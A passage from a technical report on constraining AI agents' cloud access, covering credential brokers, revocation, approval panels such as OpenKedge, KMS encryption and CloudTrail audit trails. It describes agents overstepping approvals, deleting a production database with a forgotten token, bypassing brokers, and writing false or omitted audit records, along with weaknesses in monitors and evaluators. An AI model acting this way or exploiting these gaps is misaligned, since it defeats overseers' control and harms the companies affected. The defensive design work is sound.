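A proxy can hide a key from an agent and still let the agent misuse it. The proxy has to parse a request before it can check it, and each service has its own request format, so a developer in a hurry may build a proxy that adds the credential to whatever the agent sends. This makes the proxy a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority to carry out the agent's requests without checking them. If the credential can stop or delete any of the 100 servers, the agent still has all 200 combinations of action and server, even though it never sees the key.

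Brokers can also make an investigation harder. If ten agents share one credential through a proxy, the cloud's log shows the same name for all of them. The proxy's log may identify the agent, but a reviewer has to match the two logs, which is uncertain if several agents made similar requests at the same time. Giving each agent a separate session, with its own name and source identity, avoids this problem.

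Short-lived tokens offer much less protection when a program stores them with a longer-lived one. Many OAuth services issue an access token that expires soon and a refresh token that can obtain new access tokens for weeks or months. A thief who steals a file containing both can keep obtaining new access tokens. CB4A therefore has no refresh tokens, so when a token expires, the agent has to prove its identity and submit a new request.

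A broker also gathers many secrets in one place. In March 2026, attackers planted credential-stealing code in published packages of LiteLLM, which companies use to route requests to AI services and which holds their keys for those services. Hartman cites an estimate that the campaign took more than 300 gigabytes of compressed credentials and affected about 500,000 corporate identities. CB4A's broker is meant to erase each secret from memory as soon as it issues a token, but an attacker who controls the broker while it issues the token can copy the secret. Hartman rates this threat as critical and accepts that the design can't eliminate it.

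None of this helps if the agent can go around the broker. If PocketOS had used a broker for its agent's normal work, the forgotten domain token would still have worked. Hartman recommends blocking direct network connections from agents to the services behind the broker, and checking those services' logs for calls made with credentials that the broker didn't issue. Hartman acknowledges that blocking may not be feasible on shared development machines, which is a serious gap for coding agents.

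### Withdrawing a credential before it expires

Suppose that five minutes after the agent receives its credential, the engineer learns that server 37 runs the yearly accounts after all. The credential is valid for another 10 minutes, but the company wants to revoke it now.

Many kinds of token are difficult to revoke before they expire. A service can often check a token's signature and expiry time without contacting the issuer, which is fast but doesn't detect revocation. Services also reuse stored access decisions, and network faults can delay revocation further. Hartman concludes that some delay is unavoidable when the agent calls such services directly, and treats very short token lifetimes as the main protection.

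AWS evaluates the role's current policies on every request, so an administrator can cut off a session by changing them. Removing the issuing program from the trust policy isn't enough, because that only prevents new sessions. The usual method is to add an explicit denial for every session that began before a chosen time:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Deny",
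    "Action": "*",
    "Resource": "*",
    "Condition": {
      "DateLessThan": {"aws:TokenIssueTime": "2026-12-07T18:05:00Z"}
    }
  }]
}
```

This denial also cuts off every other agent that took on the same role before 18:05, and each needs a new credential to continue. To stop only one engineer's tasks, the administrator can base the condition on the source identity instead. That works only if the issuing program gave each session the right source identity at the start.

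A policy change takes time to reach all of AWS's systems, and AWS doesn't guarantee how long. When an administrator revokes a role's sessions through the AWS console, the console sets the cut-off time about 30 seconds ahead to catch sessions that begin while the change is spreading. The PocketOS deletion took less than a third of that time. A monitor that isolates an agent automatically can start the policy change sooner than a person could, but the change still takes time to spread.

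The denial soon stops working if the agent uses its server's own credentials, because AWS automatically replaces them with a set whose later issue time doesn't match the condition. The administrator then has to detach the role from the server or deny all the role's requests, regardless of when the credentials were issued.

A permanent token works until somebody revokes it, and to do that they have to know it exists. At PocketOS, nobody had a reason to look for the one in the unrelated file.

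### NIST's agent identity project

In a February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked how organizations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys, and how an agent should prove that it acts for a particular person. The comment period ended on 2 April. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that the paper drew more than 600 responses.

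*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) sets out ten design principles from NIST. Booth published it on 27 October with two NIST colleagues and a co-author from the research organisation MITRE. According to Biometric Update, the principles call for each agent to have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and for access that is minimal, temporary and revocable. They cover consumer agents as well as business ones, whereas the earlier concept paper concentrated on businesses. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle.

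In September, NIST (2026) also finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. The concept paper had listed that work among the guidance the project would apply.

NCCoE has since released a summary of the comments and now accepts feedback at any time. Its page uses the term "SI agents" because a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". NCCoE still has to run the project's demonstrations and write the final practice guide, which is to include example systems built in its laboratories from commercial products.

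## Credentials issued for one approved action

For server 37, the issuing program could narrow the agent's credential because an engineer had already named the server in a ticket. If the agent picks the server itself, something else has to judge that choice before a credential is issued. In one family of designs, the agent has no standing permission to change anything. It proposes a change, and a separate system gathers the relevant facts and checks them against written rules. A credential is issued only if the proposal is approved, and it covers only that change.

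The agent still needs to prove who it is before it has any permissions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this the bootstrap paradox and resolves it by separating identity from the authority to act. A starting identity shows which program is asking, and the system grants authority only after evaluating the user, the policy and the specific call. Someone who stole the maintenance agent's starting identity could use it to submit proposals but not to stop a server.

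### How OpenKedge handles a proposal

*OpenKedge* (He and Yu, 2026) presents a protocol, with a working prototype, that follows this pattern on AWS. Suppose an agent proposes to stop server 37. OpenKedge looks up which other resources depend on the server and whether it is receiving traffic. A policy engine then applies rules written in Cedar and approves the proposal, rejects it or passes it to a person. Approval produces a contract that specifies the permitted action, resource and time period. OpenKedge turns the contract into a session policy, and STS issues a temporary credential with that policy attached.

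In one example rule, an agent may not change a record that a person edited in the past hour unless the agent's trust score is at least 0.8. When two proposals conflict, OpenKedge ranks them by a weighted sum of each proposer's authority and trust score, and discards proposals that are too old.

He and Yu tested the design on two simulated cloud failures. In one, an agent proposed deleting a server it thought was unused, although other services depended on it. In the other, an agent proposed shrinking a group of servers during peak traffic. OpenKedge blocked both proposals. Repeated runs with the same 10,000 proposals gave identical decisions and logs. Policy checks took 11 milliseconds on average, and the system handled up to 3,200 changes per second.

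There were only two cases, and in both the policy engine had access to the decisive fact. People also have to write the rules by hand, which He and Yu name as a limitation, so no rule covers a hazard that nobody foresaw. In a further test of the prototype, reported in *Sovereign Agentic Loops*, He and Yu (2026) added a check that each proposal fits the agent's stated justification. The policy rules stopped 93% of the unsafe proposals, and the new check stopped the other 7%.

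### From one policy check to several evaluators

In OpenKedge, one mistaken policy decision is enough to release a credential. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026) describes the Distributed Trust Framework, which adds a panel of evaluators on top of OpenKedge and records everything they considered.

The framework first builds what He and Yu call a Justification Proof. It is a structured record with five fields:

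JP = (M, S, Π, R, B)

| Field | Contents | Possible entry for server 37 |
|---|---|---|
| M, mutation | The exact change | Stop server 37 |
| S, state | The facts at the time of the decision | No traffic for 14 days, no known dependent services |
| Π, policy | The rules that apply, with their versions | An owner may have an idle server stopped |
| R, risk | The risk class and the approval it requires | Low, since an operator can restart the server |
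| B, boundary | The most that the credential may allow | Stop server 37 within five minutes, if it still has no traffic |

The boundary consists of the action, the resource, the time limit and any obligations, such as the repeated traffic check. As in CB4A, the agent's own reasoning plays no part in the decision. He and Yu describe the record as only a claim until the evaluators have approved it, and despite its name, it doesn't prove that the change is safe.

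The prototype has seven evaluators of five kinds. Two check policy, two check dependencies and current state, one estimates risk, one simulates the change, and one refers the question to a person. Each receives the same record and returns a signed vote to approve, reject or abstain. A low-risk change needs three approvals from at least two kinds of evaluator, and a high-risk change needs four from at least three kinds. For protected resources, the dependency evaluators and the person also have a veto.

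With k as the number of approvals required and r as the number of rejections that blocks a change, the voting rule is:

```
reject     if an evaluator with a veto rejects, or rejections >= r
approve    if no veto is used, rejections < r, and approvals >= k
escalate   otherwise
```

Suppose k is three and r is two for server 37. A proposal to stop the server passes with three approvals, one rejection and three abstentions. With two approvals and one rejection, it goes to a person. If the server is protected and a dependency evaluator rejects the stop because the server runs the yearly accounts, that rejection blocks the stop even if the other six evaluators approve.

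After approval, a credential broker translates the boundary into a session policy and requests an STS session. The credential must satisfy

scope(credential) ⪯ B

which means that its actions, resources, period and obligations can be narrower than the boundary but never broader. Just before the call, the broker checks that the request matches the credential and repeats the obligations. If server 37 has started receiving traffic since the vote, the broker refuses to stop it.

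Finally, the framework stores the proposal, the context, the policy, the five-field record, every vote, the voting rules, the decision, a reference to the credential, the attempted change and its outcome. It does this for refused proposals too. An ordinary activity log would show that the agent stopped server 37. These records also show which facts the evaluators had, so a reviewer can tell whether an evaluator misjudged a dependency or had no information about it.

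### A test with 10,000 synthetic changes

He and Yu tested the framework in a simulated cloud, with 50 runs of 200 requests each. The requests comprised 3,500 deletions of resources, 4,500 changes to production settings and 2,000 emergency actions. Of these, 2,400 were unsafe: 900 had records that lacked information about dependencies, 650 had records that were out of date, 350 targeted protected resources, 300 were attempts to use an approval for something else or after it had expired, and 200 involved malformed output from an evaluator.

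The same requests also went through two simpler systems. One gave the agent standing credentials and kept ordinary logs. The other checked policy first but carried out approved changes with the same standing credentials.

| Measure | Distributed Trust Framework | Standing credentials | Policy check alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests stopped | 100% | 0% | 86% |
| Mean resources exposed per approval | 1 | 450 | 450 |
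| Misused or expired approvals refused | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Decisions reconstructed from the records | 99.9% | 23.0% | 58.7% |

The policy check stopped most of the unsafe requests but did not narrow the credential, so each approval still exposed an average of 450 resources.

A decision under the framework took 58.3 milliseconds on average. Building the record took 18.5 of those milliseconds, running the evaluators 24.3, counting the votes 3.1 and issuing the credential 12.4. The slowest 1% of decisions took at least 171.3 milliseconds.

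He and Yu then removed one part at a time. With a single evaluator instead of a panel, 61 of the 200 malformed cases would have gone through. Without the narrow credential, all 300 attempts to misuse an approval became possible, because requests again reached the cloud under a role with broad permissions. Without the combined evidence record, reviewers could reconstruct only 52.1% of decisions. These results support using the parts together, since each addressed a failure that the others did not.

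### What a score of 100% means

He and Yu built the system, wrote its rules and generated the unsafe requests. They acknowledge that the 100% score shows only that the prototype enforced its configured rules in a controlled test, not that the rules were right. The 900 requests with missing dependency information illustrate the difference. A program can easily refuse a record with an empty field, but it can't detect that a fact is missing if nobody created a field for it.

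He and Yu also don't report how many of the 7,600 acceptable requests the framework approved. The score is incomplete without that number, because a system that refused everything would stop every unsafe request too. They do report that the framework successfully processed all 2,000 emergency requests, but they give no approval rate for ordinary work, where needless refusals would push engineers to bypass it.

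He and Yu's account of the policy check's failures is inconsistent. They attribute the 336 unsafe requests it let through to stale state or missing dependency information, but they also report that it refused none of the 300 attempts to misuse an approval. If the 336 include those 300, only 36 can have come from stale or missing information, and most of the framework's advantage would come from narrowing the credential, with little from the panel of evaluators. If the 336 don't include them, the policy check missed 636 of the 2,400 unsafe requests and stopped 73.5%, rather than 86%.

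The timings are probably too low. The latency breakdown omits writing to the evidence store, although the design treats a change as incomplete until the store has the record. In a later paper, *Sovereign Execution Broker*, He and Yu (2026) timed a related broker against live AWS services. Issuing the STS credential took a median of 46.7 milliseconds (although one passage gives 105.2), checking the current state took 85.3, and the broker added 136.9 in total. That total is more than twice the framework's mean, even without a panel of evaluators. The delay is still small for a change that an engineer might otherwise take several minutes to approve.

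### Session lifetimes and the evidence store

He and Yu give a median credential lifetime of 300 seconds for destructive actions and 120 seconds for emergencies. Both are below the 15-minute minimum that AWS sets for STS sessions, so something else must enforce them, such as an end time in the session policy. The framework's broker checks expiry only for calls that pass through it. Without an end time in the policy, an agent that held the credential directly could use it for the full 15 minutes.

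A short-lived credential can also work more than once. If an operator restarts server 37 after two minutes, the agent could stop it again with the same session. In the later broker, He and Yu address both problems. They acknowledge the 15-minute minimum, route calls through a proxy where AWS's policies can't express a limit, and give each approval a number that the broker accepts only once.

He and Yu name Amazon QLDB, a database designed to reveal changes to past entries, as the evidence store. AWS's *Services in Full Shutdown* lists QLDB as closed since 31 July 2025, and Willison (2024) had noticed the announcement of the closure a year earlier. Nobody could therefore have deployed the framework as described when the paper appeared in 2026. He and Yu may have run their test before the closure, but they don't date it.

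A replacement would need to offer similar protection. AWS suggested its Aurora PostgreSQL database, but *Moving from Amazon Quantum Ledger Database (QLDB) to ledger in Azure SQL* (Vanhove, 2024) points out that Aurora PostgreSQL doesn't provide cryptographic verification. Vanhove was writing for Microsoft, which sells a competing product. The later broker also uses PostgreSQL and signs each record, so an altered record would be detectable, but a deleted one might not be.

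### Stale facts and evaluators that fail together

An approval can become wrong before the agent makes the approved change. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 security advisories for flaws, all since fixed, in three agent products. In 12 of them, the agent carried out an action that the approval didn't cover. In the other five, an approval remained in effect after the facts behind it had changed, such as when a script was rewritten.

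The framework's final check narrows this gap but doesn't close it, because traffic to server 37 could start just after the broker runs it. Santos-Grueiro proposes that the service making the change should verify the approval in the same operation, and accept each approval only once. In one test, three models working as coding agents tried to publish software after somebody had withdrawn permission. Checking only whether the software had changed let all 12 attempts through, while the combined check stopped all 12.

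AWS customers can't rewrite the operation that stops a server, but AWS checks the AgentMayStop tag when it decides whether to allow the stop. The owner can therefore still block the stop after the vote by removing the tag.

Repeating a check doesn't help if the important fact was never in the record. Suppose server 37 runs the yearly accounts, but its entry in the company's inventory doesn't mention them. The record shows 14 days without traffic and no dependent services. All seven evaluators read that record, so all could approve, and the final traffic check would also pass. He and Yu concede that evaluators with a common data source offer less protection than their number suggests.

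Suppose each of the seven evaluators wrongly approves one unsafe request in ten. The probability that at least four wrongly approve the same request is about 0.27% if their errors are independent, but 10%, the same as for one evaluator, if all their errors come from the same faulty record. Signatures don't solve this, since an authorised source can sign false information. He and Yu (2026) list this among the remaining risks of their design in *Sovereign Assurance Boundary*.

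AI evaluators may share blind spots as well as data. He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, tested panels of models on synthetic infrastructure changes, with 120 unsafe scenarios run five times each. An agent that checked its own proposals approved 18.5% of the unsafe ones. A panel in which every evaluator used the same model did no better, approving 21.0%. A panel with different models and different specialities approved 0.3%, or about two in 600, and wrongly rejected 3.1% of the safe changes.

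The gap between the two panels may overstate the benefit of mixing models. Some of the improvement may come from stronger evaluators, because the single-model panel used only a compact model while the mixed panel could use two leading ones. In a separate simulation, He and Yu made the mixed panel's errors fully correlated, and its rate of unsafe approvals rose to 8.4%. For the maintenance agent, a second source of facts, such as the finance team's calendar, might therefore help more than an eighth evaluator reading the same inventory.

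### Emergency access

Waiting for the usual approvals during an outage could prolong the damage, so the framework lets a company set different voting requirements for emergencies. It still requires the five-field record, a narrow credential, stored evidence and a later review. For example, an agent that has to restart one failed database would get access to that database rather than an administrator's full permissions.

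Under this arrangement, no agent can make any change while the broker is down, including one that would repair it. The later design by He and Yu therefore gives people emergency credentials that are outside the agent's path and have their own authentication and auditing. The company has to store those credentials where no agent can find them, unlike the token at PocketOS.

### Which changes justify the cost

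A delay of 58 or even 137 milliseconds is negligible for a firewall change, but the design has larger drawbacks. In one simulation, the later broker refused 4.2% of requests because it rejected any approval if the target had changed since the vote, even if somebody had only edited a description or a tag. AWS also began rejecting STS requests when the broker's throughput reached about 240 per second. He and Yu recommend the design for infrequent, high-risk changes and advise against it for rapid control loops.

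A panel of AI models is slower and more expensive. In the *Semantic Quorum Assurance* test, the median check took 1.45 seconds for low-risk changes and 4.12 seconds for high-risk ones, at an average cost of about half a cent and eight cents. He and Yu use a risk score to decide whether a change needs two, four or seven evaluators:

base risk = max(share of resources affected × privilege, γ × irreversibility, λ × data sensitivity)

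risk = 1 − (1 − base risk) × (1 − η × uncertainty)

Every input lies between 0 and 1, and the company sets the weights γ, λ and η. Taking the maximum prevents a low score on one factor from hiding a high score on another. With all the weights at 1, permanently deleting one volume has a risk of 1, even if it is a tiny part of the account. Stopping server 37 might have a base risk of 0.1, because an operator can restart it. If half the relevant information is missing and uncertainty is 0.5, the risk rises to 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, and the stop gets a closer review.

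Some proposals will still reach a person, and the score should keep their number small to limit consent fatigue. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) warns that this fatigue can also lead people to approve overly broad permissions.

Deleting a database, granting permissions and exporting customer records are good candidates for a full panel because a mistake may be impossible to undo. Reading performance data doesn't need a panel. When an engineer has already chosen server 37 and can restart it within minutes, the issuing program's narrow session policy gives most of the protection without a vote.

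## Encrypted storage and control of the keys

A system that records every proposal, vote and outcome collects detailed information about a company's servers, staff and customers. Anyone who read the record for server 37 would learn which engineer asked for the shutdown, what the server did and which rules allowed the request. Companies encrypt such records, and whoever controls the encryption keys helps determine who can read the records.

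### Two keys for every record

On AWS, the decision records could go into S3, a storage service that keeps files in containers called buckets. S3 has encrypted every new file automatically since January 2023. By default it also manages the keys, so it decrypts a file for anyone with permission to read it. A customer who wants separate control creates a key in AWS's Key Management Service (KMS). S3 then uses envelope encryption, in which one key encrypts the data and another key encrypts the first key. AWS describes four steps for storing a file:

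1. S3 asks KMS for a data key.
2. KMS generates one, encrypts a copy of it under the customer's KMS key, and returns both the plain and the encrypted copy.
3. S3 encrypts the file with the plain data key, then removes that key from memory.
4. S3 stores the encrypted data key beside the encrypted file.

When somebody requests the file, S3 sends the encrypted data key to KMS. KMS decrypts the key, and S3 uses it to decrypt the file. As AWS's *Generate data keys* explains, customers can't download this type of KMS key, and KMS doesn't store the data keys. A thief who copied the encrypted files and their encrypted data keys would still need KMS to decrypt the keys.

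Uploading a file requires permission to generate a data key, and downloading a file requires permission to decrypt, so an administrator can let a program write records that it can't read. Uploads sent in several parts require both permissions, but decision records are usually small enough to send whole.

### The key policy as a second check

Every KMS key has exactly one key policy, and a role policy can't replace it. If the storage team accidentally opens the bucket to the whole company, people without access to the key still can't read the records.

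AWS's *How to use KMS and IAM to enable independent security controls* demonstrates this with one role that manages the bucket, one that manages the key and one that reads and writes the data. The sample policy for the storage administrator contains a mistake that shows why the second check is useful. The policy allows every S3 action and includes a statement meant to deny access to the files, but that statement names only the bucket, so it doesn't cover the files inside. S3's permissions would therefore let the administrator download them, and only the lack of access to the key prevents this. Withholding the key doesn't prevent the administrator from deleting the files, because deletion doesn't require decryption.

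Two common settings weaken the separation. AWS's *Default key policy* explains that a new key's policy normally lets the account's administrators grant use of the key through ordinary role policies. The people who manage access to the bucket may then be able to grant access to the key too. A company can remove that statement from the key's policy, but if the policy then names only one user and somebody deletes that user, the company has to ask AWS Support to restore control of the key. An administrator who can change the monitor's trust policy could also take on the monitor's role and read everything. Keeping both the key and the monitor's role in a separate AWS account, run by the security team, prevents both problems.

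The other setting, S3 Bucket Keys, saves money by having S3 temporarily keep a bucket-level key instead of calling KMS for every file, which can cut the cost of KMS requests by up to 99%. AWS's *Reducing the cost of SSE-KMS with Amazon S3 Bucket Keys* notes that later requests using the stored key aren't checked against the key policy. A reader might therefore keep access for a while after an administrator removes it from the key policy.

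### Labels that separate tasks and customers

One key can protect records from many tasks or customers. To keep these records apart, a company can use an encryption context, a set of non-secret labels that KMS binds to the encrypted data. AWS's *Encryption context* explains that decryption fails unless the request includes the same labels. S3 uses the file's full name as a label by default, and a company can add its own, such as the task.

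The labels don't work as passwords. AWS writes them unencrypted to the activity log, and S3 stores them and supplies them automatically when somebody downloads a file. To separate readers, the key policy has to compare the labels with facts about the caller. This statement lets the maintenance agent generate data keys only for records labelled with its own task:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Principal": {
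    "AWS": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/server-maintenance"
  },
  "Action": "kms:GenerateDataKey",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringEquals": {
      "kms:EncryptionContext:Task": "${aws:PrincipalTag/Task}"
    }
  }
}
```

The issuing program sets the Task tag when it requests the agent's credential. It must also add the upload and the key request to the session policy, which otherwise only allows the agent to stop server 37.

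A similar condition on decryption can separate customers' records. If an agent's session is tagged for customer A, KMS will not decrypt a record labelled for customer B, even if a mistake in the bucket policy lets the agent request it. This works only if no other policy statement gives the agent broader access to the key. Bucket Keys also undermine the method, because S3 then uses the bucket's name as the default label and KMS no longer checks each file.

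According to an article published by RSA Conference, encryption context doesn't replace access controls, and systems often lose the context when they rely on shared services and broad permissions. For example, an export service that can decrypt every customer's records could become a confused deputy if it doesn't check which customer the request is for.

### What each role could do if compromised

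Suppose the company gives the agent, the monitor and the security team separate roles:

| Role | Permissions | What an attacker could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance agent | Upload records for its own task | Write false records or omit true ones |
| Monitor | Download and decrypt records | Copy every record and suppress alerts |
| Security team | Change the key policy, disable or delete the key | Make every record unreadable |

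The agent has no permission to read or delete records, but it could still destroy one by uploading a file under the same name. The new file replaces the old one unless the bucket keeps earlier versions or uses write-once storage.

AWS warns that key administrators can grant themselves permission to use a key. An attacker with the security team's role could therefore add permission to decrypt the records, but still could not download them. The monitor can do both, so it is the best target for someone who wants to read the records. The company can reduce that risk by running a separate monitor session for each customer, but the monitor would then miss patterns that span several customers.

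### Secrets and personal data in agent logs

An ordinary activity log lists actions and resources. Explaining an agent's choice may also require logging its prompts, messages and tool outputs, which can contain passwords or customers' details. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events*, part of a common standard for collecting such records, permits software to capture what users send to the model.

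*Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) examined 45 coding-agent sessions from one developer's workstation. Strings resembling credentials appeared in 1,326 of the 102,233 raw records, in 16 of the sessions. People typed 44 of those records. The other 1,282 were the agents' own messages or tool inputs, which suggests that agents often repeat a secret once they have seen it. A more reliable pattern match found five distinct tokens, which appeared 208 times.

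Secrets can also get into an agent's context through debugging output. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, 2026) analysed 17,022 skills, add-ons that give agents new abilities, and found security problems in 520. Debug logging caused 73.5% of the vulnerabilities, because agent software passes the model whatever a skill prints.

Messages between agents can carry more personal data than the final answer. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested five models in 1,000 invented scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and business. Sensitive data that the task didn't require appeared in 68.8% of the messages between agents and 27.2% of final outputs. The models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024, so current rates may differ. This matters for storage because a log that includes messages between agents copies their contents into one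 place.

### Redaction, separate keys and limited retention

Redaction removes sensitive text from a record before storage. Khan and K S built a log that kept only approved fields, and it contained no credential-like strings. This is weak evidence for redaction by pattern matching, because the log left out all prompts, messages and command text, where most secrets would appear.

Automatic redaction filters can miss sensitive text. AWS describes its filter for personal data as probabilistic and warns that it doesn't check the inputs a model writes for tools. In Khan and K S's sessions, those inputs accounted for 628 of the 1,326 records with credential-like strings.

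Removing all the text from the records makes failures harder to explain. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, used an AI debugger to look for the decisive error in each of 220 failed runs of three agent systems. The debugger found the right step 30% of the time with full records, and 17% of the time when the records lacked the agents' inputs and the descriptions of the task and system. If planted text had led the maintenance agent to stop the wrong server, a fully redacted record would show the stop but not the text that caused it.

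Replacing only the secret preserves more evidence. A placeholder such as "cloud token" shows a reviewer what kind of secret was there. It could also include a keyed fingerprint, which would let the reviewer tell whether two records originally contained the same token without revealing it.

With separate keys, the company can keep the full text but restrict who can read it. The monitor could decrypt the action, server and verdict with one key, while only approved investigators could decrypt the prompts and tool outputs with another. However, the secrets remain in storage, and the monitor can't check rules that depend on the prompts or tool outputs.

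Deleting logs after a set period limits how much an attacker can steal at once, but evidence may disappear before anyone needs it. In Khan and K S's data, the median gap between one session writing a file and another reading it was 8.8 days. A seven-day limit would have removed the record of the original change in more than half of those cases. A mistaken shutdown of server 37 might go unnoticed for even longer, until somebody needs the server for the yearly accounts.

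A reasonable compromise for the maintenance agent is to remove known secrets from the log first, keep the full text encrypted under a restricted key for a few months, and keep the short decision record for years. Temporary credentials left in the log soon expire, but permanent ones need replacing even if the log is encrypted.

### Disabling and deleting keys

Disabling a KMS key is reversible and blocks new KMS requests almost immediately, but services may continue using data keys they already have. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* gives the example of a server with an encrypted disk. The server keeps reading and writing after somebody disables the KMS key, because its hardware holds the data key. If somebody then detaches the disk, they can't attach it again while the KMS key is disabled. Disabling the disk's key is therefore a poor way to stop an agent running on that server.

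Disabling the key for the decision records can cause more immediate trouble, because the monitor can no longer decrypt them and the agent can't upload new ones. If the system blocks actions it can't record, maintenance stops; otherwise, the agent continues without an audit trail. CloudTrail, AWS's activity log service, has a similar dependency when customers encrypt its files with their own key. AWS's *Encrypting CloudTrail log files, digest files, and event data stores* warns that customers can't create or update a log configuration unless the key policy gives CloudTrail the permissions it needs.

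Deleting a key makes everything encrypted under it permanently unreadable, including any encrypted copies. This can be useful when a company has to erase one customer's data and has given that customer a separate key. But a single deletion request can also destroy evidence by making years of records unreadable.

AWS therefore imposes a waiting period of 7 to 30 days before it deletes a key, with 30 as the default. Nobody can use the key during that time, but an administrator can cancel the deletion. The customer can also set an alarm for attempts to use the key, though the whole period could pass without an attempt if the key protects an archive that people seldom open.

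In 2026, AWS began recording when each key was last used and added a policy condition that can block the disabling or deletion of recently used keys. AWS's example protects a key for 365 days after its last use. Old audit records may need a key that has gone unused for longer, and an agent asked to remove unused keys could delete it. For audit keys, it is safer to explicitly deny deletion in the organization limits, provided that the key administrators can't change those limits.

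### What encryption doesn't protect

Encryption at rest protects stored data from people who can't use the key. An authorised agent receives the plaintext and can email it to a stranger or copy it into a less protected log. The KMS log may show that the agent's session decrypted a record, but not what the agent did with it. Encryption wouldn't have prevented the deletion of PocketOS's database, because Railway's API could delete the volume without decrypting it.

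An encrypted log can also be false or incomplete. KMS generates data keys for false records as well as true ones. When Bucket Keys are off, each upload leaves a KMS log entry with the file's name, so a reviewer can find deleted records by comparing those entries with the files in the bucket. But if the agent stops a second server and never uploads a record of it, the comparison won't reveal the omission.

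## How an audit trail is recorded and protected

When the maintenance agent stops server 37, AWS itself records the API request in its activity log, CloudTrail, so the agent can't leave it out. CloudTrail covers only what reaches AWS, so a reviewer also needs the company's own records to find out why the agent stopped the server and who approved it.

### One log record, field by field

A shortened CloudTrail record of the stop could look like this, modelled on a sample in AWS's *CloudTrail log file examples*:

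```json
{
  "eventTime": "2026-12-07T18:01:12Z",
  "eventSource": "ec2.amazonaws.com",
  "eventName": "StopInstances",
  "awsRegion": "eu-west-1",
  "userIdentity": {
    "type": "AssumedRole",
    "arn": "arn:aws:sts::111122223333:assumed-role/server-maintenance/idle-server-37",
    "accessKeyId": "ASIAEXAMPLE37",
    "sessionContext": {
      "attributes": {"creationDate": "2026-12-07T18:00:30Z"},
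      "sourceIdentity": "dana@example.com"
    }
  },
  "sourceIPAddress": "10.0.3.17",
  "vpcEndpointId": "vpce-0a1b2c3d",
  "requestParameters": {
    "instancesSet": {"items": [{"instanceId": "i-0a1b2c3d4e5f60037"}]}
  },
  "responseElements": {
    "instancesSet": {"items": [{
      "instanceId": "i-0a1b2c3d4e5f60037",
      "currentState": {"name": "stopping"},
      "previousState": {"name": "running"}
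    }]}
  },
  "requestID": "5d0f6c1e-EXAMPLE"
}
```

| Question | Fields | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who? | userIdentity | A session of the server-maintenance role |
| What? | eventName, requestParameters | Stop server 37 |
| When? | eventTime | 18:01:12 UTC on 7 December |
| From where? | sourceIPAddress, vpcEndpointId | The company's private network |
| With what result? | responseElements | The server went from running to stopping |

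"Stopping" means AWS had accepted the request but the server hadn't finished shutting down. AWS also records refused requests, with an error code and usually a message, so a reviewer can see what an agent tried to do.

It is harder to establish whom the agent acted for. AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element* defines the source identity as the original user behind the request, but this value is only as reliable as the issuing program that supplied it.

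The record doesn't include the reason for the stop, the approval behind it, or the policy that allowed the request. It also doesn't show whether server 37 had the AgentMayStop tag at the time. According to AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events*, customers can add tags and the conditions that AWS evaluated, but only in CloudTrail Lake, a searchable log store. Even there, records about deleted resources lack the resources' tags. CloudTrail Lake closed to new customers on 31 May 2026, according to AWS's *CloudTrail Lake availability change*.

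### Linking the request, the decision and the API call

To fill these gaps, a company can put shared identifiers in its own records and in AWS's. The session name is a convenient place for one, because the issuing program chooses it and CloudTrail repeats it in every record of the session. The name "idle-server-37" isn't good enough, since the agent may stop the same server several times a year. Suppose the company uses task and decision numbers instead:

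| Record | Written by | Identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer's request | Ticketing system | Task 8841 |
| Tool call | Agent's program | Task 8841, call 3 |
| Governance decision | Policy engine | Task 8841, call 3, decision 5120 |
| Credential issued | CloudTrail | Session task-8841-decision-5120, access key ID |
| Server stopped | CloudTrail | The same session name and key ID, and a request ID |

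A reviewer who starts with the stopped server can follow the session name to decision 5120, which records the rules and facts behind the approval, and then to the engineer's ticket. The reviewer can also start with a ticket and find everything the agent did for it.

One session can make several API calls, and they all share its name. AWS returns a request ID with each response, and the agent's program can save that ID with the tool call so that a reviewer can match the tool call to the exact API call. If the connection drops before the response arrives, the reviewer has to match them by action, server and time.

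As with the source identity, the agent shouldn't be able to choose these identifiers. Reviewers also have to compare the contents of linked records, because a decision to stop server 37 doesn't justify stopping server 38, even if both records have the same identifier.

### What CloudTrail records by default

AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events* describes four types of event, and only one is on by default:

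| Event type | Example | On by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Stopping a server or changing a role | Yes |
| Data | Reading or deleting a stored file | No |
| Network activity | A request through a private connection to AWS | No |
| Insights | An unusual rise in bucket deletions | No |

Every request to AWS's server API counts as a management event, so CloudTrail records the request to stop server 37 without any setup. Reads of individual files in a storage bucket are data events, which CloudTrail doesn't record by default. If an agent copied 10,000 customer files out of a bucket, the default settings would leave no record of those reads. Activity in AWS's own gateway and policy engine for agents also counts as data events, so a company that checks its agents' tool calls there has to turn on that logging and pay extra for it.

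AWS customers can search the past 90 days of management events in each region for free. To keep events longer, they create a trail, which delivers log files to a storage bucket. AWS delivers the first copy of management events for free but charges for the storage. A trail can cover one region or all of them, and a single-region trail would not record the agent starting or stopping a server in another region.

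CloudTrail delivers log files about five minutes after an API call on average, according to AWS's *Getting and viewing your CloudTrail log files*, but AWS doesn't guarantee this time. An agent that took nine seconds per deletion, as one did at PocketOS, could make about 33 deletions in that time. The files don't list events in chronological order, so a reviewer has to sort them. When a record arrives late or corrects an earlier one, CloudTrail adds a note with the reason.

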